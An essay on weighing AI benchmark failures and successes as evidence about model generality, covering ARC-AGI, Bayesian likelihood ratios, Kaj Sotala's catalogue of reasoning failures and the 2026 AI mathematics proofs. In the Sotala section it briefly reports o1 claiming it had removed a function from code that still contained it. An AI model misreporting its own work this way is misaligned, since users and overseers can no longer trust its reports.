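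The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The first three versions fitted that standard because ordinary people could solve them. Ordinary people may not be able to solve a test of invention, and if most of them fail it too, low scores for AI will be much weaker evidence that AI is less general than people.

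## Working out how much a failure should change one's mind

If ARC-AGI-4 follows the pattern of the first three versions, AI systems will score badly on it at launch. A failure is informative only if one hypothesis made it more likely than another did. People who think models can transfer their reasoning expect low scores almost as confidently as people who think models can't, so the scores will do little to settle the disagreement.

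### Four hypotheses

At least four accounts of current models fit a record of failing new tests:

- Trained skills: models have a very large number of skills, but each works only close to what they have practised. Thane Ruthenis, quoted in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, thinks a model finds the most similar problem it has stored and fills in the details, while people build a fresh picture of the problem in front of them.
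- Missing component: models lack a specific ability that more training of the present kind won't supply. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* calls the symptom "sleepwalking", because the models seem to respond to a blend of similar problems from training and not to the actual situation.
- General but unreliable: models can reason about new problems but often slip, and they slip less as they improve.
- Matter of degree: models generalise, but less widely than people. *Large language models are general but not that general* takes this view, noting that a typical person handles a far wider range of tasks after far less practice.

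| Hypothesis | New test at launch | Same test six months later | Its successor at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained skills | Low scores, unless the tasks resemble familiar ones | High if developers trained on similar tasks, otherwise low | Low again if the format is new |
| Missing component | Low on tasks that need the component | High on published tasks that developers trained on, low on unseen ones | The same kind of error again |
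| General but unreliable | Middling, with answers that vary between attempts | Higher, even without training on similar tasks | Higher than the first test's launch scores |
| Matter of degree | Below people, especially on unfamiliar tasks | Closer to people | Below people again, but by less |

The hypotheses overlap, since a model could be both unreliable and less general than people. The trained-skills and missing-component hypotheses are especially hard to tell apart, because both predict that developers can fix failures on any published test and that the fix won't carry over to other tasks. The calculations below simplify the four hypotheses to whether or not models transfer their reasoning widely.

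### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if models don't transfer, divided by its probability if they do. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The table starts from even odds. All of its probabilities are invented.

| Result | Probability if models transfer | Probability if they don't | Chance afterwards that they don't |
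|---|---|---|---|
| Failure at launch on a test filtered against models | 0.95 | 0.99 | 51% |
| Failure on an unfiltered, unseen test | 0.2 | 0.7 | 78% |
| Quick success without training on similar tasks | 0.6 | 0.1 | 14% |

Almost any model would fail the filtered test at first, because its makers kept questions that models got wrong. Failing it has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.95, or 1.04, so it should barely change one's mind. Failing the unfiltered test has a ratio of 3.5, which turns even odds into 3.5 to 1. Quick success has a ratio of one sixth, which shifts even odds the other way, to 1 to 6.

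A pass on the filtered test would be much more informative than a failure. With the same invented numbers, a model has a 5% chance of passing at launch if it transfers and a 1% chance if it doesn't, so a pass would lower the probability that models don't transfer from 50% to 17%.

People who agree on all these probabilities can still disagree about whether models transfer after seeing the result, because they started with different views. After a failure on the unfiltered test, someone who was 90% sure that models don't transfer should become 97% sure, and someone who thought it only 10% likely should move to 28%.

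### Why five failures are not five pieces of evidence

Sceptics often list several failed benchmarks. If the results were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 3.5, five failures would multiply the odds by 3.5⁵, or about 525, and raise a probability of 50% to 99.8%.

But benchmarks often share causes of failure. If all five tests present their puzzles as pictures, a model that reasons well but interprets images poorly will fail them all, so after one failure we should expect the others. Suppose that, after the first failure, the chance of failing each further test is 0.8 for models that transfer and 0.9 for models that don't. Each extra failure then multiplies the odds that the model doesn't transfer by only 1.125. After five failures, those odds are 3.5 × 1.125⁴, or about 5.6 to 1, a probability of about 85%.

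When five models fail the same test, their failures aren't independent either, because developers use similar data and methods. One reader who replied to the 2025 essay on surprising failures says that models' mistakes have become more similar as models have improved, and infers that these shared failures will also disappear together.

### Sotala's argument

Kaj Sotala wrote that essay, which makes an unusually careful case that failures on easy tasks reveal something deep. Its argument has five steps:

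1. Models do so many harder things that one would expect them to manage these tasks too.
2. They fail anyway, and in strange ways.
3. Their training must already have included plenty of similar material, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation.
4. What they learn therefore doesn't generalise well, and a system that can't extend its learning to easy tasks will not cope with the novelty an AGI must face.
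5. Developers could fix any of these failures with a little training, so later success on the same tasks would be no evidence that models were closer to AGI.

Several examples involve a stock response overriding the facts. When Sotala was planning a story about federal agents investigating a haunted hospital, Claude suggested that they pose as health inspectors, although they had the legal authority to walk in. It wrote an older child's thoughts when asked for a toddler's, but corrected the passage easily when told to rewrite it. Sotala recognises the same habit in himself, because he once thought of playing a video game to pass the time during a power cut.

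Other examples show a model failing to learn from its mistakes. Sotala quotes a player who repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same strategy in one conversation, while encouraging it to try something new. In another case, o1 reported that it had removed an outdated function from a program but returned code that still contained it.

It can look like cheating to count failure as strong evidence and success as none. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains why. Before a test, the average of one's possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must equal one's present belief:

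P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

If failure would raise one's belief in a hypothesis, success has to lower it. Yudkowsky's example of breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The courts judged an accused woman guilty if she had led a bad life, and also if she had led a good one, because witches supposedly try to appear virtuous.

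The unfiltered test in the table satisfies the rule. Suppose the belief that models don't transfer starts at 50%. The chance of failure is then 45%, which would raise the belief to 78%, and the chance of success is 55%, which would lower it to 27%. The average of the two updated beliefs, weighted by their chances, is 50%, the same as the starting belief.

Sotala can count failures as evidence and dismiss successes without breaking the rule, as long as the two come from different tests. The failures came before he published the tasks, and the successes he dismisses would come afterwards. If it is certain that developers trained on the published tasks, a model might pass with probability 0.98 whether or not its reasoning transfers between tasks. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so someone who was at 78% after the original failures should stay at 78% after a pass.

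However, Sotala says only that developers *might* fix the failures, so success would still be weak evidence of transfer. Suppose there is a fair chance that nobody trained on the tasks, so models pass with probability 0.95 if they transfer and 0.7 if they don't. Passing then lowers the probability that they don't transfer from 78% to 72%.

The asymmetry disappears for a fresh test of the same kind. If someone writes new, equally simple tasks and keeps them private, a pass should count against the hypothesis about as strongly as the original failures counted for it. Using the probabilities for an unfiltered test, a pass would lower confidence in the hypothesis from 78% to 57%. Humanity's First Exam comes fairly close to such a test. The five best models of late 2026 answered about 97% of its elementary questions correctly on a single attempt, even though those questions were chosen partly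 because earlier models got them wrong.

Another problem is that Sotala's failures came from everyday use and from people who had posted their own examples, and nobody counted the simple tasks that models got right. If a model fails 1% of simple tasks, someone who tries 500 has a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. A collection of surprising mistakes is therefore likely under almost any hypothesis. The tic-tac-toe games are better evidence because the model lost in the same way repeatedly, which is hard to explain as a rare slip.

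### Replies and Sotala's change of mind

One reader tried the sliding-tile puzzle without drawing anything, writing out every thought as a model does. The reader forgot moves, confused the current position with the target and repeatedly wrote "oops" before finding the 15-move solution. Another reader objected that the text still appeared as a grid on the first reader's screen, while a model receives it as a single line. Even so, the exercise suggests that part of the models' difficulty came from having to track the board in words.

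When others tried newer models, o3 and o4-mini both found the answer of 15 moves, o3 by writing a search program without being told to. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right search method but didn't run it, and gave an answer of 23.

A reply from the writer of *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* says that people have often claimed a particular failure proves language models can't reach AGI, only for the next models to succeed. Models had overcome some of that writer's own hardest challenges within four months. The reply also says that it is very difficult to tell a basic inability to generalise from unreliability that will shrink as models improve.

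Sotala answered that his claim was different because it didn't depend on any particular task. He added that the history could also be read the other way, since enthusiasts had said of each new model that it had stopped applying templates, and had been wrong each time. Both histories are real, but neither settles the question without a count of failures over time. A steady fall in the number of simple tasks that models get wrong would suggest that the failures reflect unreliability or a difference of degree.

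Sotala's most important concession was about reasoning models. He was originally 70% confident that they would not change the overall picture. While replying to a comment, he considered how they might succeed, and realised that a model could learn to check whether anything it had written was unrealistic or contradicted an earlier detail. This check might catch most of the errors on his list. He cut the 70% to "something like 30% at most" and updated the essay. He also explained that he thought reaching AGI would probably take at least a few more breakthroughs, not that the present type of model was incapable of it.

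He does not appear to have published a later revision. The comments from later in 2025 are mixed. GPT-5 still lost at tic-tac-toe in the usual way, but its reasoning version blocked the trap and won. When Claude Opus 4 was asked whether a coach's messages stayed within a ten-sentence maximum, it said they had fewer than ten sentences and therefore broke the rule.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

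Successes should be weighed in the same way as failures. The most striking are AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, lists them in order. In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and in October it released hundreds of other solutions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

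Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the Riemann proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers accepted it.

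A model can't look up a proof that nobody has written, so these results rule out the crudest form of the trained-skills hypothesis, in which models only retrieve stored solutions. They are also evidence of transfer. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge says the argument descends from one that the mathematician Stepanov used on a related problem. Stepanov's argument used a key tool that whole numbers seem to lack. Alpöge says he guided the work to a situation analogous to a simpler one they already understood, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. One of Claude's steps was to work out how long a chain of operations would have to be to replace the missing tool.

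This resembles the case of the students who solved the radiation problem after a hint. The person supplied at least part of the analogy, and the model worked it out in full on a problem harder than any those students faced.

The Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain as a case of companies trying many famous problems and announcing only the ones that happen to suit AI. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says people had named it in advance more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Shortly before the announcement, a forecasting site's prediction for the solution was 2035, although many of its forecasters had probably not updated their predictions for some time.

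A physics example has an even clearer record. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026), a former physicist, describes hearing well-informed people disagree about whether language models were close to the limit of their abilities. He publicly challenged AI companies with a problem from his old field. He wanted a task he knew was hard because he had tried something similar. He also wanted it to require heavy calculation rather than a new idea, because nobody can tell how hard a new idea is to find until someone finds it. A month later, Claude had completed the calculation, which gives a very precise description of particle interactions in a simplified theory.

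All of these tasks have definite answers, and developers can train models on huge numbers of mathematical problems that a program can grade. The proofs are therefore much weaker evidence about reasoning in areas without such answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models would have produced these proofs with probability 0.3 if their skill transferred widely and 0.2 if it was confined to checkable subjects. Someone who thought the two equally likely before seeing the proofs should then give wide transfer a probability of only 60%.

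Sotala had expected models to keep improving at maths, programming and logic, but to discover little that was new and to generalise poorly to other subjects. The proofs are new discoveries, so they count against the prediction about discovery if it included mathematics. They don't affect the prediction about other subjects.

### The sceptics' best reply

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows AGI has arrived. His main points are that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, that Claude depended on Lean and its huge library of formalised mathematics, and that few other fields have anything similar. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

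Marcus's point about human guidance applies to the Riemann proof but not to every result. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an internal Claude model with discovering a faster method for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was widely believed, implied that no method could be this fast. The comparison with Deep Blue is also strained, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write programs and stories. But Marcus is right that the ability to check an answer matters. Even Yudkowsky, who finds the proof alarming, expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test".

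De Toffoli and Duede object that the AI proofs do not give people understanding. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version of that proof would be about 60,000 pages long. The objection is a serious one about the proofs' value to mathematicians, but it has little bearing on transfer, because an unreadable proof can still depend on using a method from one problem to solve another.

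Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, offer a deeper reason to doubt that success in mathematics will carry over to other tasks. They distinguish systems that explicit equations can describe from complex systems, such as people and societies, that keep changing in ways no equation captures. In their view, human intelligence and the world it deals with are both complex systems, so no computer program can reproduce that intelligence.

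The argument relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. The argument's example of a non-ergodic process is a bet that multiplies a person's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth across many people grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 is 1.05. But a typical person loses about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9. The average across a crowd of players is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to one of them.

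They argue that machine learning has a similar problem. A good test score predicts later performance only if later situations come from the same distribution as the training and test data, and in human life situations keep arising that don't. On this view, a system that produces a proof has succeeded in the kind of stable, rule-governed subject where computers should do well, which doesn't show how it would handle a negotiation or a friendship.

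That is probably a sceptic's strongest reply, because it explains the successes and predicts where they should stop. But it shows only that good performance in new situations isn't guaranteed, not that it's impossible. A model may have learned something that still holds when the situation changes, as people often do.

Landgrebe and Smith are more careful than many sceptics about benchmarks. They cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 programming problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They conclude that such audits weaken the case for general intelligence without providing a case against it. (Some of the flaws actually made the model look worse than it was, because the tests rejected correct solutions.)

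Landgrebe and Smith also predict that models will fail on tests that developers can't train for and that testers keep renewing, because models can't handle sequences absent from their training data. Their paper, dated 9 October 2026, doesn't discuss that year's proofs. A proof of an open problem is a long sequence absent from the training data, and so is a winning game of ARC-AGI-3 on a private level. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that both take place under fixed rules, but they would then need to narrow the prediction to open-ended situations, where it is much harder to agree on what counts as success.

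### Moving goalposts and explaining failures away

AI's defenders often accuse sceptics of raising the standard for intelligence once AI meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* traces the complaint through several decades. People once treated chess as a test of thinking, but they stopped after Deep Blue won. When GPT-4.5 passed a version of the Turing test in 2025, the news attracted little attention. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets their definition.

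Changing the test is sometimes the right response. Deep Blue had no ability except chess, which showed that a machine could play great chess without the broad intelligence people had thought it would need. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) states the general principle that a benchmark is invalid if a system without the claimed ability can pass it. A sceptic who applies this principle should say in advance which simpler method could pass the test. Otherwise, the sceptic can dismiss any success by saying that the system must have used a shortcut.

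Kalaitzidis goes further and wants tests to show that a system has the right internal mechanism as well as the right behaviour. This could make the sceptic's position impossible to test, since a sceptic could define the mechanism so that no current design has it. But Kalaitzidis accepts that the approach should be rejected if it predicts performance in new conditions no better than ordinary benchmarks do.

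Defenders can make the opposite mistake. Pesce (2026) argues in *Quacks, Ergo Duck* that the breakdown of AI tests is proof that AGI exists, because AI has become hard to measure for the same reasons human intelligence is. By Yudkowsky's rule, tests that worked well would then have to be evidence against AGI, which few people would accept. Some benchmarks are no longer useful because models pass them too easily, but a benchmark can also break down because of contamination or bad questions.

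Defenders of a model's general intelligence often blame its failures on the prompt, the harness or the pictures. Any of these explanations can be correct, but someone who accepts five of them without checking makes the same mistake as a sceptic who dismisses five successes as shortcuts.

People on either side can fairly revise the test after a surprising result if the result also changes their opinion. A sceptic who said in 2024 that no language model would solve ARC-AGI puzzles may reasonably propose a harder test now, but should be less confident that models will fail it.

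### A test that would separate the hypotheses

No published test appears to have all the features needed to tell the four hypotheses apart. One that did would work like this:

1. Both sides register their predictions. Before anyone runs the test, they publish the probability they give to each range of scores, so that the likelihood ratio is fixed before the result is known.
2. Independent designers create several unseen formats. Each format shares its abstract structure with a task that the models have mastered. Half of the tasks also need a suspected missing component, such as keeping track of a changing situation, and the other half are equally unfamiliar but don't. The designers don't use models to choose the questions.
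3. Developers disclose their training data to an auditor, who searches it for tasks with the same structure or format.
4. People take the test under matched conditions, with the same instructions, examples, notes and number of attempts. The results include those who give up.
5. Six months after publishing the first test, the designers give a second one without warning. It keeps the structure of the first but changes the format.

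The designers should give the second test to the original models as well as the new ones. Suppose the original models score 20% on both tests. If a new model scores 90% on the first and 25% on the second, it has mostly learned the published format. If it scores 90% on both, its improvement has carried over.

| Hypothesis | Unfamiliar tasks that need the suspected component | Equally unfamiliar tasks that don't | Second, unannounced test |
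|---|---|---|---|
| Trained skills | Fail | Fail | Fail, even if models now solve the first test |
| Missing component | Fail | Pass | Fail only where the component is needed |
| General but unreliable | Right on some attempts, wrong on others | Much the same | Fewer errors from newer models |
| Matter of degree | Somewhat below people | Somewhat below people | Some of the improvement carries over |

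Existing tests have some of these features. Von Hippel announced his challenge before any model had met it. ARC-AGI-3 used new formats and tested people, but its human baselines came only from those who finished each level. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra had practised on similar games. Training data will be the hardest part to obtain, because developers treat it as a trade secret. An auditor could search it under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the number of similar tasks and how closely they matched.
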